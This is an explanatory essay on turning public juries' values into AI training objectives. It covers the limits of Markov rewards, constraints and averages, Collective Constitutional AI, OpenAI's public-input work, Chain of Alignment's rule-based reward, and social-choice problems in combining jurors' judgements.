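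Another test had a car cross a busy junction. All the systems crashed about as often as one that acted at random, but they learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, because the system moves on to its second goal when the first is too hard. A jury that put safety first would more likely want the car kept off the road. It would need to add a threshold, such as a maximum crash rate, and apply the priority order only below it.

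### What one reward can't express

Standard reinforcement learning uses a single reward, called a Markov reward, that depends only on the current situation and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed with such a reward.

Equal treatment is a simple case. Suppose two villages must get the same kind of clinic, mobile or fixed, and the jury doesn't mind which. A reward would assign a value to each type in each village and add them up. The two matching plans would have to tie and score higher than both mixed plans. But the matching plans and the mixed plans use the same four values, so the two pairs have the same combined total, and at least one mixed plan must score as high as a matching one. Abel and colleagues give the reverse case, in which an agent must choose different actions in two situations.

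The programmer can solve this by including the first village's clinic in the description of the situation when the system decides about the second village. Abel and colleagues left out rewards that depend on the whole history because the number of possible histories grows too quickly for a system to learn from them. They found an efficient way to check whether a suitable reward exists and, if it does, to construct it. The method requires a complete model of a finite environment. In random tests on small environments, some tasks nearly always had no suitable reward, and the share of tasks without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

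*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a result that applies more directly to juries. If a system has several goals, a single reward can rank every policy correctly only when the ranking comes from a weighted sum of those goals. Apart from trivial cases, such as a limit that no policy can break, a single reward therefore can't express a strict priority, a threshold, or a rule that judges each policy by its worst result.

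They found the same for two other kinds of instruction. The first concerns caution. A juror may prefer a certain benefit of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble averages 5.5, and no Markov reward can express the usual formulas for such caution in every environment. The second concerns what remains possible, as in "the user must always be able to undo what the agent did". A designer could write a suitable reward for one known environment by listing every situation from which undoing is possible, but the same reward would fail in others.

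These proofs require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including bad ones. If the reward only has to rank one chosen policy first, a suitable reward exists for any policy that involves no randomness and depends only on the current situation. Skalse and Abate chose the stricter test because training rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the others affects what the system ends up doing. A programmer who already knew the best policy could write a reward for it, but would have little need to train a system to find it.

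Machines can still learn many such tasks with lexicographic or constrained methods. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several separate rewards can always characterise a set of acceptable policies if those policies involve no randomness. This is a practical reason to keep the jury's limits separate from its weights rather than adding everything up at the start.

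### Limits that can't all hold

Suppose the jury wants the villages to get at least 40% of the doses and the service to prevent at least 9 deaths. Preventing 9 deaths leaves at most 25% of the doses for the villages, so no plan meets both requirements. Jurors can easily miss this conflict if they agree on each limit on a different day. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) leaves one principle of equity out of its method for combining people's values because that principle often makes the problem impossible to solve.

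Training can reveal such a conflict. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means the system can't meet the limit. The programmer must then decide which failure is better, and the possible rules disagree:

| Rule | Villages' share | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the 40% floor, then prevent as many deaths as possible | 40% | 8.4 |
| Prevent 9 deaths, then give the villages as much as possible | 25% | 9.0 |
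| Split the difference | 32.5% | 8.7 |

A rule that counts how many limits a plan meets would rank the last plan lowest, since it meets neither, although some jurors might think it the fairest. The Brussels jury's guarantee of primary needs could raise the same problem. Organisers can avoid leaving the choice of rule to the programmer by asking jurors to rank their limits, or by testing the limits together before the jury goes home.

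### Limits that hold only on average

A developer might promise that at most 1% of a chatbot's replies will be harmful. If 10 of every 1,000 users are in a mental health crisis, harmful replies could go to all 10 of them and nobody else without breaking the promise. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the usual multiplier method because it guarantees safety only on average. Its alternative, a fixed penalty that applies only to violations, also limits the average rather than each reply.

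Averages over time have a similar weakness. Constrained decision processes usually give later results less weight in their totals, so generous service to a village this year can offset neglect five years later.

*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) instead sets a limit for every training example, each with its own multiplier. For instance, the model's probability of refusing must be at least one set value for each harmful request and at most another for each harmless one. In tests on small language models, this reduced the worst violations and largely preserved performance. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar idea for control systems, with a neural network that sets a separate penalty for each situation.

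Even these limits are weaker than "never". A model that refuses each harmful request 99% of the time will comply with about one in 100, and meeting a limit on the training examples doesn't guarantee meeting it on new ones. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) shows that a literal "never" corresponds to an infinite penalty, under which the system must give zero probability to every course of events that breaks the limit. If every policy carries some risk of an accident, no policy qualifies. A programmer can sometimes enforce "never" outside the learning process, for example by removing the agent's access to a bank account, but can't enforce "never give harmful advice" this way.

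### When jurors reconsider "never"

Suppose a jury says that a hospital's software must never send home someone who is having a heart attack. The hospital tests several settings on the records of 10,000 patients with chest pain:

| Heart attacks missed | Patients kept overnight |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 6,000 |
| 0 | 10,000 |

Going from five missed heart attacks to one takes 750 extra overnight stays for each patient saved. Avoiding the last one takes another 4,000 stays and means keeping everyone overnight. Some jurors may decide they meant "hardly ever", especially if a doctor explains that full wards endanger other patients. Others may want the hospital to find more beds.

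None of the British, Belgian or German juries on AI voted again on an absolute limit after seeing what keeping it would sacrifice, so they provide no direct evidence of how often jurors would relax one. The British kidney votes are the closest evidence, since most jurors who called an explanation important chose not to give up any accuracy for one. But calling something important is a weaker commitment than setting an absolute limit, and these jurors were not revising an earlier decision.

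A juror who gives up a limit after seeing its drawbacks is not necessarily correcting a mistake. Some limits protect rights, and a juror can understand the question and still refuse to trade a right for a benefit. A table of drawbacks can also push jurors towards whatever the hospital measures. It would be fairer to ask jurors for their reasons before showing them the drawbacks of keeping the limit, and to show alongside these how breaking it would affect the patients concerned.

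Software can also relax a limit without anyone's approval. Hounie and colleagues' method includes an option that loosens the limit for individual cases where it conflicts most with the main goal, with a penalty set by the developer. The lower the penalty, the larger the exceptions. This is sensible when a few training examples are faulty, but the cases it loosens the limit for may also be the patients the jury was trying to protect. The developer could list the cases with the largest exceptions and let the jurors decide which to accept.

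## Turning written principles into a reward

Weights and limits only work for things that can be counted, such as deaths, doses or miles. They don't work when a jury wants a chatbot to treat distressed people with respect. However, a language model can read the jury's written principle and grade how well a reply fits it, so programmers don't need to turn the principle into numbers first. Developers could instead train on ratings from a representative set of people, but then jurors would have no text to read and correct.

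### From a sentence to a score

Anthropic researchers introduced a method of this kind, Constitutional AI, in 2022. Its "constitution" is a list of written principles. The chatbot writes two replies to the same message, and a language model grades them by picking the one that better fits a principle from the list. Suppose a nervous patient asks the clinic's chatbot whether she can skip her appointment. The chatbot writes one reply warning that missed appointments waste other people's time, and another telling her that many patients feel nervous and offering a call from a nurse. If the principle is to choose the more respectful reply, the grader will probably pick the second.

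Developers train another model on many such choices, typically using the Bradley–Terry formula, to score single replies. That score becomes the chatbot's reward in reinforcement learning.

A rule-based reward doesn't need the comparisons, because the grader checks each reply against several precise rules and a formula combines the results into one number. *Chain of Alignment* prefers this approach because some constitutional principles are very broad. A grader has to make its own value judgement to pick the reply with "the most good qualities", but it can check fairly objectively whether a reply cites a source.

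### Collective Constitutional AI

The first major trial with public input took place in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. The organisers left out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in spring 2023, so the filter may have excluded a large minority.

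Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reproduces the invitation, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own, but can't reply to one another. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

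The researchers then cut the list to 275 statements. Most of those they removed were duplicates, nonsensical, abusive or irrelevant, but they also removed ideas that they thought training could not achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". That was a technical decision in 2023, but an AI agent with an email account could report a crime, so removing the same statement today would be a decision about values.

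To choose among the 275, Huang and colleagues used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they vote, and here it found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. The measure multiplies the estimated share who agree in each group:

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2

A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72. A statement supported by everyone in the larger group but only half of the smaller group scores 0.5, even though it has a large majority overall. The researchers took statements in descending order of score until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They chose 95 to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution, because they expected training to work best with a list of similar length.

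Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They tried to change as little as possible, but this edit turns a standard that a reply can meet into a quality to maximise. Someone who wants a respectful chatbot may not want the most deferential one. The principles also had no weights, although some presumably mattered to people far more than others. Nobody had said which should take priority if two conflicted.

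### What changed in the model

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's and one using Anthropic's. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

The models were almost equally capable. They correctly answered 72.3% and 72.4% of general knowledge questions, and 85.6% and 85.2% of school maths problems. People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. The model with Anthropic's constitution scored 22 Elo points higher on harmlessness, which is equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. That difference was only just statistically significant, and the paper labels the score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another.

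The clearest difference was in a test of social stereotypes, where the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability. This is encouraging, but it comes from one training run per constitution and a kind of benchmark that researchers have criticised. It also doesn't show that public input was the cause, because a developer who added the same sentences about disability and impartiality might have got the same result.

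Other differences were less predictable. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence, while the other model declined to answer. But the public's model refused political survey questions more often, probably because of its principles about impartiality. This made its answers 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of Americans in every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Training a model on the public's principles can therefore make its answers less like the public's own, which may be what people wanted from a neutral assistant.

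Huang and colleagues did not measure whether the model followed its constitution. When they asked it about the public's principles, it tended to agree with them, but a model can express agreement with a principle and still violate it. In early 2025, *C3AI* noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow specific principles.

### OpenAI's public input and later work

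OpenAI asked people about replies instead of principles. Its Model Spec is a public document describing how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. A fuller account followed in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each prompt, and explained their rankings.

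OpenAI then had a language model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Random rankings would have agreed half the time if OpenAI measured agreement on pairs of replies. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% may overstate support for the Spec. Earlier training had exposed the ranker to data about human preferences, and OpenAI acknowledges that this probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. The ranker's agreement with people could come from that training instead. Having the same model rank the replies without the Spec would show how much of the agreement the Spec accounts for.

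OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposed rules. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that helped the ranker match the participants' rankings more closely. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked the changes against people's written reasons. The researcher noticed that people would want the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But the researcher's method is impractical for hundreds of thousands of rankings, because a person can't read that many.

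OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), it accepted a change on political content for a broad audience, but declined or deferred changes on tailored political content and on erotica for adults. Reviewers considered dangers that can't be seen in a single reply, such as mass political manipulation. That concern is reasonable, but participants had judged each reply in isolation and had no chance to weigh it. A citizens' jury could have heard a witness on manipulation before answering. OpenAI also didn't show participants the final proposals, so it can't be sure that it understood their views correctly.

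This input changed a document and affected the reward only indirectly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company trains models towards the Spec and tests them against it, using different techniques for different kinds of behaviour. Staff from across the company approve the final text. Some of its rules are absolute, while others are defaults that users can change. OpenAI is less willing to let public input alter the most authoritative rules, so the public has most influence over the defaults.

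Anthropic's current approach relies on its own staff. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic presents the document as its vision for the model, gives the reasons behind it, and uses it directly in training. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, describes helping to write it as an Anthropic employee. The Collective Intelligence Project has joined the companies behind the Stanford forum on AI agents. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* announces a survey on how far people would trust an agent and what they would trade for convenience, but describes no plan to train a model on the answers.

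### Objectives from the public, rules from experts

*Chain of Alignment* instead has the public set objectives, so that people don't have to predict what a rule will do. It covers three kinds of conversation about mental health: requests for information, non-urgent requests for advice, and crises. About 600 Americans set the objectives in two online dialogues, with about 300 in each. Seven mental health experts revised the objectives between the dialogues and also helped write rules to achieve them.

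The first dialogue produced more than 1,000 statements about what a chatbot should achieve, avoid or respect. The researchers ranked them by max-min bridging agreement, which is the share of people who agree with a statement in whichever group agrees least. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other:

| Statement | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone | Group-aware consensus | Max-min agreement |
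|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest seeing a doctor | 84% | 84% | 84% | 0.71 | 84% |
| Never guess at a diagnosis | 90% | 80% | 87% | 0.72 | 80% |
| Explain things simply | 96% | 76% | 89% | 0.73 | 76% |
| Joke to lighten the mood | 99% | 50% | 83% | 0.50 | 50% |

Both measures rank the joke last, although 83% of people support it. But they rank the other three in opposite orders. Huang and colleagues' cut-off would admit only "Explain things simply", because strong support in one group can make up for weaker support in the other. Max-min agreement doesn't allow this, so it ranks "Suggest seeing a doctor" first.

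Max-min agreement gives small groups a lot of power, and somebody has to choose the groups. *Chain of Alignment* grouped people by age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, political party, income, and their use of and attitude to AI. A group that makes up 1% of a sample of 300 has three members, so one objection lowers its support to 67%. In the first dialogue, only about ten people voted on each statement and software predicted the other votes, so roughly 97% of the votes behind the ranking were predictions.

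In the second dialogue, people voted directly on the revised objectives, which limited the harm from any bad predictions. An objective was kept if more than 75% of all participants and more than 66% of the least supportive group backed it. Each kind of conversation ended up with five to seven each of good outcomes, bad outcomes and values. Support for each complete set was between 96% and 98% overall, and between 92% and 96% in the least supportive group. In the sample, 29% of people were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 10% of Americans. This enthusiasm probably did little to inflate support, since even the least supportive group was strongly in favour, but it may have affected which ideas people proposed.

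### A reward from two rules

The experts ended up with between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of conversation. They then said whether each rule would help, hurt or not affect each objective. A rule's alignment with an objective is the share of experts who said "help" minus the share who said "hurt". If five of seven said "help" and one said "hurt", the alignment is 4/7, or 0.57. A rule's weight is its average alignment across all the objectives. The weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.65.

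The grader, OpenAI's model GPT-4o, scored how well a reply followed each rule on a five-point scale from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it). The reward is a weighted average:

reward = sum of (rule score × rule weight) / sum of rule weights

Two of the rules for crises are to acknowledge the user's distress immediately and to give advice in enough detail to act on. Suppose their weights are 0.6 and 0.3, and the grader scores two replies:

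| | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges distress | 0.6 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Gives enough detail | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.5 | 0 |

Reply A scores (1 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.3) / 0.9 = 0.5. Without the weights, both replies would score 0.25.

The formula leaves out how people ranked the objectives in the second dialogue, because a rule's weight is a plain average across the objectives. If the public cared far more about getting someone to safety than about making them feel reassured, the reward would still count the two equally. The paper's mathematical appendix has a place for such priorities, so a developer could add them easily.

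To test the reward, mental health experts rated how well 65 replies served the objectives, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.841 with the reward. With only 65 replies, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.75 to 0.90. Given one reply that the experts rated positively and one they rated negatively, the reward would rank them correctly about 96% of the time. The measured correlation was 0.833 without the weights, so the weights made no detectable difference, perhaps because the experts considered every rule helpful to some degree.

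This is good evidence that the rules capture what mental health experts think serves the objectives, but weaker evidence about the public, who never rated the replies. If the profession overlooks something, the rules and the ratings would both leave it out. The paper also suggests that a grader could skip the rules and judge replies directly against the objectives. Testing that would show whether the rules improve accuracy or mainly make the reward easier to inspect.

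Nobody trained a model on this reward. Training would be a harder test, because a chatbot learns to produce whatever scores highly, including replies that the grader overrates. A reward that is accurate on 65 ordinary replies can still fail on the unusual ones that emerge during training.

### Agreement on vague words

Two of the objectives in *Chain of Alignment* are that a chatbot should leave people feeling validated and that it should not give them a clinically inaccurate picture of mental health. Almost everyone can support both, but they conflict when a user is sure they have a disorder that a doctor has ruled out. If half the public would want the chatbot to sympathise and say little, and the other half would want it to correct the user, the developer can't tell from the 96% support for the objectives which to do.

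Specific statements can still win broad agreement. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) examines a 2018 Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where residents voted 612 to 29 for better traffic flow, especially on Scottsville Road, and 509 to 23 for officials to abstain on projects they had a connection to. The vague statements came later, when the team behind Polis asked Anthropic's model Claude to write new ones that were likely to win agreement, such as "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community". Claude wrote these from its own summary, which had already left out the street names and the complaints about developers.

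This comparison isn't fair, because the residents' statements were the ten most popular of nearly 900 and residents never voted on Claude's. But it suggests that some of the vagueness comes from summarising, which organisers can control. They could keep the original wording, or ask people to vote on cases where two objectives conflict. OpenAI found that its own staff often reached real consensus once they had written down the trade-offs precisely. The public might not, since colleagues at one company probably disagree less.

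### The grader's own values

Even a carefully written principle won't cover every case. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares a model applying principles to a judge. Both have to apply general words to situations the drafters did not foresee and choose between plausible readings. A grader that has learned from its training data that respect means formality will reward formal replies, even if the jurors meant kindness. A more capable grader may understand the principle better, but as OpenAI points out, intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs to make.

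Precise rules reduce this freedom but do not remove it. One rule in *Chain of Alignment* is never to tell users that a recommendation "will" improve their symptoms. A reply that calls a treatment "certain to help" avoids the word "will" but makes the same promise. Whether it passes depends on whether the grader applies the rule literally or considers its purpose.

Developers can limit a grader's freedom with examples, much as courts limit judges' freedom with precedents. The Model Spec includes examples of good and bad replies, often to prompts where the right answer is a close call. A jury could supply its own examples, which would help the grader more than another adjective in the principles would. Developers could also run graders built on different models and ask the jury about the replies the graders disagree on, though this would miss any bias the graders share.

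### Rules that change each other's effect

The formula in *Chain of Alignment* assumes that each rule helps or hurts independently of the others. Suppose a chatbot acknowledges someone's distress, then wrongly advises them to stop taking their medication. With the weights above, the response scores 0.33 if the advice is too vague to follow and 1 if it gives clear instructions. Detail makes good advice more useful and bad advice more dangerous, but the formula adds the same credit for it in both cases.

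A rule against dangerous advice would lower both scores, but detail would still raise the reward. *Chain of Alignment* acknowledges this problem and suggests learning how rules interact from a large set of expert-rated replies, as OpenAI researchers have done with rule-based rewards for safety. A developer could also make safety a constraint, so that a dangerous reply gets no credit for anything else. Constitutional AI has a similar difficulty when principles conflict. Huang and colleagues let the model resolve these conflicts, and say that in practice such choices need much more human input.

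### Consensus as a computed pattern

Connor mainly criticizes Polis for treating consensus as a pattern for software to find, when it should be something people achieve by talking. Language models can produce "illusions of consensus", in which a group appears to agree on a text that nobody could act on. The leader of a Dutch civic association told Connor that it had stopped using Polis after one trial, in which the platform reported consensus among seemingly unrelated statements.

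In the constitution trial, people voted for each statement, but nobody voted on the constitution as a whole. If each of its 95 ideas had 90% support, and disagreeing with one made people no more likely to disagree with another, only about one person in 22,000 would accept all 95. Real opinions on different ideas are related, so the share would be higher, but the example shows how a list of popular statements can have hardly anyone's full endorsement. *Chain of Alignment* avoided this by asking people to vote on the complete set of objectives after considering each one.

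Caputo describes Collective Constitutional AI as a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus prevents the larger of the two opinion groups from outvoting the smaller, but it doesn't protect a minority of 5% inside either group in this way. The calculation also creates the groups themselves. With three groups instead of two, every statement would have needed higher support to reach 0.723, since even 89% in each would fall short.

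### Voting without deliberation

Participants in the constitution trial read statements and clicked to respond. They heard no witnesses, saw no examples of how a principle would change the chatbot's replies, and could not ask others to explain their views. Huang and colleagues accept that deliberation might have produced a more considered result. The dialogues in *Chain of Alignment* went a little further, with explanations of each kind of conversation and prompts to consider trade-offs and share experiences, but still involved far less than a jury does in four days.

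Polis's co-founder Colin Megill defends the lack of replies by arguing that most people on social media read without writing, whereas almost anyone can vote. Voting also lets a thousand people take part, far more than could sit on a jury. Discussion might not have changed much anyway, since better conversation hardly affected people's final opinions in the DeepMind experiment with the chatbot.

However, that experiment was about familiar policies, on which people may already have had firm views. Few people have thought about whether a chatbot should contradict someone in distress. Organisers could test whether deliberation matters here by having some groups vote on principles straight away and others vote after hearing from patients and therapists. Developers could then train a model on each list of principles and compare their replies.

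## Combining jurors who disagree

Jurors often still disagree when the discussion ends. A developer who wants one objective then needs an aggregation rule, and different rules can produce different winners from the same judgements.

### From the total to the worst-off juror

Suppose three jurors score two plans for the mobile clinic from 0 to 10:

| | Ana | Ben | Carl | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
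|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 | 81 | 1 |
| Plan B | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 180 | 5 |

Plan A wins a majority vote by two to one and has the larger sum of scores, but plan B has the larger product and the higher minimum. A majority vote doesn't measure how much Carl dislikes A. The sum is larger under A because Ana and Ben together gain 6 points while Carl loses 4. The product depends on proportions, and Carl's score under A is only a fifth of his score under B. The minimum depends only on the least satisfied juror's score.

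The heart transplant researchers averaged the jurors' weights, which ranks plans in the same order as adding up the jurors' scores. *Chain of Alignment* uses max-min bridging agreement, which takes the lowest agreement among groups instead of among individuals.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* puts the sum, the product and the minimum into one family of welfare functions:

welfare = (average of score^(1 − α))^(1 / (1 − α))

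The number α (alpha) sets how heavily inequality between jurors' scores counts against a plan. When α is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. When α is exactly 1, the formula is undefined, and for three jurors the cube root of the product of their scores replaces it. As α grows, the result approaches the lowest score.

| α | Plan A | Plan B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 6.33 | 5.67 | A |
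| 0.5 | 5.44 | 5.66 | B |
| 1 (product) | 4.33 | 5.65 | B |
| 2 | 2.45 | 5.63 | B |
| Infinity (minimum) | 1 | 5 | B |

The winner changes at an α of about 0.39. Few jurors could say whether they prefer an α of 0.3 or 0.5, but they could say how much Ana and Ben would have to gain to justify Carl's drop from 5 to 1. Under the sum, any combined gain above 4 points is enough. Under the product, no gain is enough, because A's product would be only 100 even if Ana and Ben both scored it at 10.

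The formula also assumes that Carl's 5 means the same as Ana's 5. If Carl expressed the same feelings in numbers twice as large, B would win on the sum by 22 to 20. Doubling his numbers wouldn't change the winner on the product, because both products would double, but adding 10 to both of his scores would make A win by 891 to 540. The *Roadmap* acknowledges that people's scores may not be comparable, and that adding them up can give fanatics too much influence. The minimum can also give one person too much influence. If all three jurors scored a third plan at 2, that plan would beat A on the minimum, although Ana and Ben would each lose 7 points and Carl would gain 1.

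### Voting on rankings

Asking jurors only to rank the options avoids comparing how strongly they feel. However, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, the only method of combining rankings that meets a short list of reasonable demands is to let one person dictate the result. The demands are that the method produces a consistent group ranking from any set of individual rankings, that the group ranks one option above another if everyone in it does, and that the group's order of any two options depends only on how individuals order those two.

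Election designers have therefore produced many imperfect rules, and the choice between them can decide the result. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third | C | B | A | B | A |

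The Borda count gives an option 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second, so C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so ranked pairs drops the narrowest of these victories, A's over B, and B wins.

The Borda result also depends on A being on the list. If the organiser removed A, which came last, B would beat C by 13 to 10. Someone who controls the list could therefore change the winner by adding an option that has no chance of winning.

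None of these rules guarantees minorities any protection. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, make this objection to the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses to choose between drafts. A language model might write 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters regard the neutral ones as interchangeable and a bare majority slightly prefers the insulting one, the Schulze method selects the insulting one.

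Chooi and colleagues propose giving every group veto power in proportion to its size. A group with 30% of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of alternatives, and that set makes up more than 70% of what the model would write. A minority of 2% could block the insult, because its members prefer the other 99%. But Carl could not block plan A, since he is a third of the jury and B is only half of the options. The protection therefore depends on the choice of model, because that determines which alternatives are likely.

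### Majorities that contradict each other

Suppose a jury agrees that the clinic should deploy a chatbot only if it is both safe and fair, and then votes:

| Juror | Safe? | Fair? | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carl | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgements are inconsistent even though each juror's are consistent. If the programmer encodes the two conditions and the jury's findings on them, the chatbot goes live, but if the programmer encodes the final vote, it does not. In either case, the programmer could truthfully say that they had followed the majority.

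List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already found it in courts with several judges. The conflict can be more extreme when a decision depends on three conditions. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. Each condition for doing so is accepted by two workers, but each worker rejects a different one, so all three oppose the sacrifice. A programmer who encoded the majority view on each condition would build a system that favours the sacrifice against the wishes of all three workers.

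List and Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. If a rule accepts every consistent set of individual judgements and treats all jurors alike and all propositions alike, then for some juries it will produce group judgements that contradict each other, leave a question open or omit something that follows from the rest.

A jury can avoid this problem by voting only on the reasons and deriving the verdict from them. This suits a programmer, whose software will have to handle cases the jury never voted on. But it works only if jurors agree on which propositions are the reasons. Someone who is certain that the chatbot should stay off might treat that as a reason to conclude that it can't be safe, reasoning in the opposite direction from Ana.

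Requiring a supermajority also helps, but the usual 70% may be too low. To rule out contradictions among *n* linked propositions, the threshold must be more than (*n* − 1)/*n*. For "safe", "fair" and "deploy", 70% is enough because the threshold only has to be more than two thirds. Adding "affordable" as a third condition for deployment means the threshold must be more than 75%. In a jury of 20, 15 people might accept each condition while a different five reject each one. Fifteen jurors would then oppose deployment, and all four results would pass at 70% even though they contradict each other.

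A supermajority rule can also leave the jury without a verdict. If 14 of 20 jurors accept "safe", 14 accept "fair", and no juror rejects both, then 12 jurors reject one condition and so oppose deployment. Those 12 fall short of a 70% threshold, but a program that checked only the two conditions would still deploy the chatbot. The organisers should therefore ask the jury about the conclusion as well as the reasons, and have the jurors discuss any mismatch further.

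### What one pooled reward loses

Most developers of language models never see such conflicts, because they pool everyone's comparisons of replies and fit a single reward to them with the Bradley–Terry formula. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe this in *Distortion of AI Alignment* as serving a "mythical user". If the model were free to give any reply, this training would make it give the reply that wins a Borda count.

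Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by dividing the highest average satisfaction any system could achieve by the average the trained system achieves. The method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take. A distortion of 5 means people could get as little as a fifth of the satisfaction available.

To illustrate their argument, suppose people value replies on a scale from 0 to 1, and *k*, which measures how consistently their choices follow those values, is 10.

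| | Share of raters | Value of A | Value of B | How often they choose A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 9.1% | 1 | 0 | Almost 100% |
| Majority | 90.9% | 0 | 0.02 | 45% |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.091 | 0.018 | 50% |

The comparisons look like a tie, although A is worth five times as much on average. The minority's preference is 50 times as strong as the majority's, but their choices are only ten times as far from an even split. If there were many replies like B and each person made one comparison, no method could identify A.

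Gölz and colleagues prove that a distortion of about *k*/2 is unavoidable when each person makes one comparison. Standard preference training does worse, with a distortion of at least about *k* when *k* is large. Nash learning achieves the *k*/2 limit. It looks for a mixture of replies that no other permitted mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons.

The gap can become much larger because developers keep a trained model close to the original one. If nearly all comparisons involve a reply C that the original model hardly ever gives, the reward reflects how A and B do against C, even though the real choice is between A and B. With *k* at 10, B can then get a higher reward than A because one rater in 5,000 loves it, even though A is worth about 500 times as much on average. This example is contrived, since C would have to appear in the data more than 20,000 times as often as A or B.

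These are worst cases, so they don't show how far any real chatbot strays from what people want. The average also assumes that one person's 1 is comparable with another's. But the first example suggests a practical remedy, which is to keep each person's answers separate. If each person compared many replies, a developer could then see that 9% of people always chose A. Later work, including *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), has looked beyond the overall average.

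### Personal models that vote

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) kept people's judgements separate by building a model of each person and having the models vote. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops and canteens to charities. Staff had been choosing the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the charities received 70% of the donations.

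The researchers recruited staff, volunteers, donors and people from the charities. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two charities should receive a donation, based on facts such as travel time, local poverty and how long each charity had been waiting. The researchers fitted a weighted sum to these answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and later chose between the two models by picking the one they thought represented them better. Ten of the 15 who completed the study chose the fitted model and five their own rule.

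When the researchers tested 14 people on 50 new questions, the fitted models predicted 83% of their answers on average, and the handwritten rules predicted 78%. One participant still chose a rule that was 76% accurate over a fitted model that was 90% accurate, because he thought policy should come from principles and didn't trust his own case-by-case answers.

When a donation arrives, each model ranks all the charities and a Borda count combines the rankings. A member of staff then chooses from the top twelve. When Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on past donations, it gave more to needier charities than the staff had, without making journeys longer.

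The models had unequal votes. All but one of the participants thought influence should depend on a person's role. On average they gave the staff 46% of the votes, the charities 24%, the volunteers 19% and the donors 11%. Lee and colleagues divided each group's share equally among its members. Only three staff took part, so each had about 15% of the votes, more than all the donors combined.

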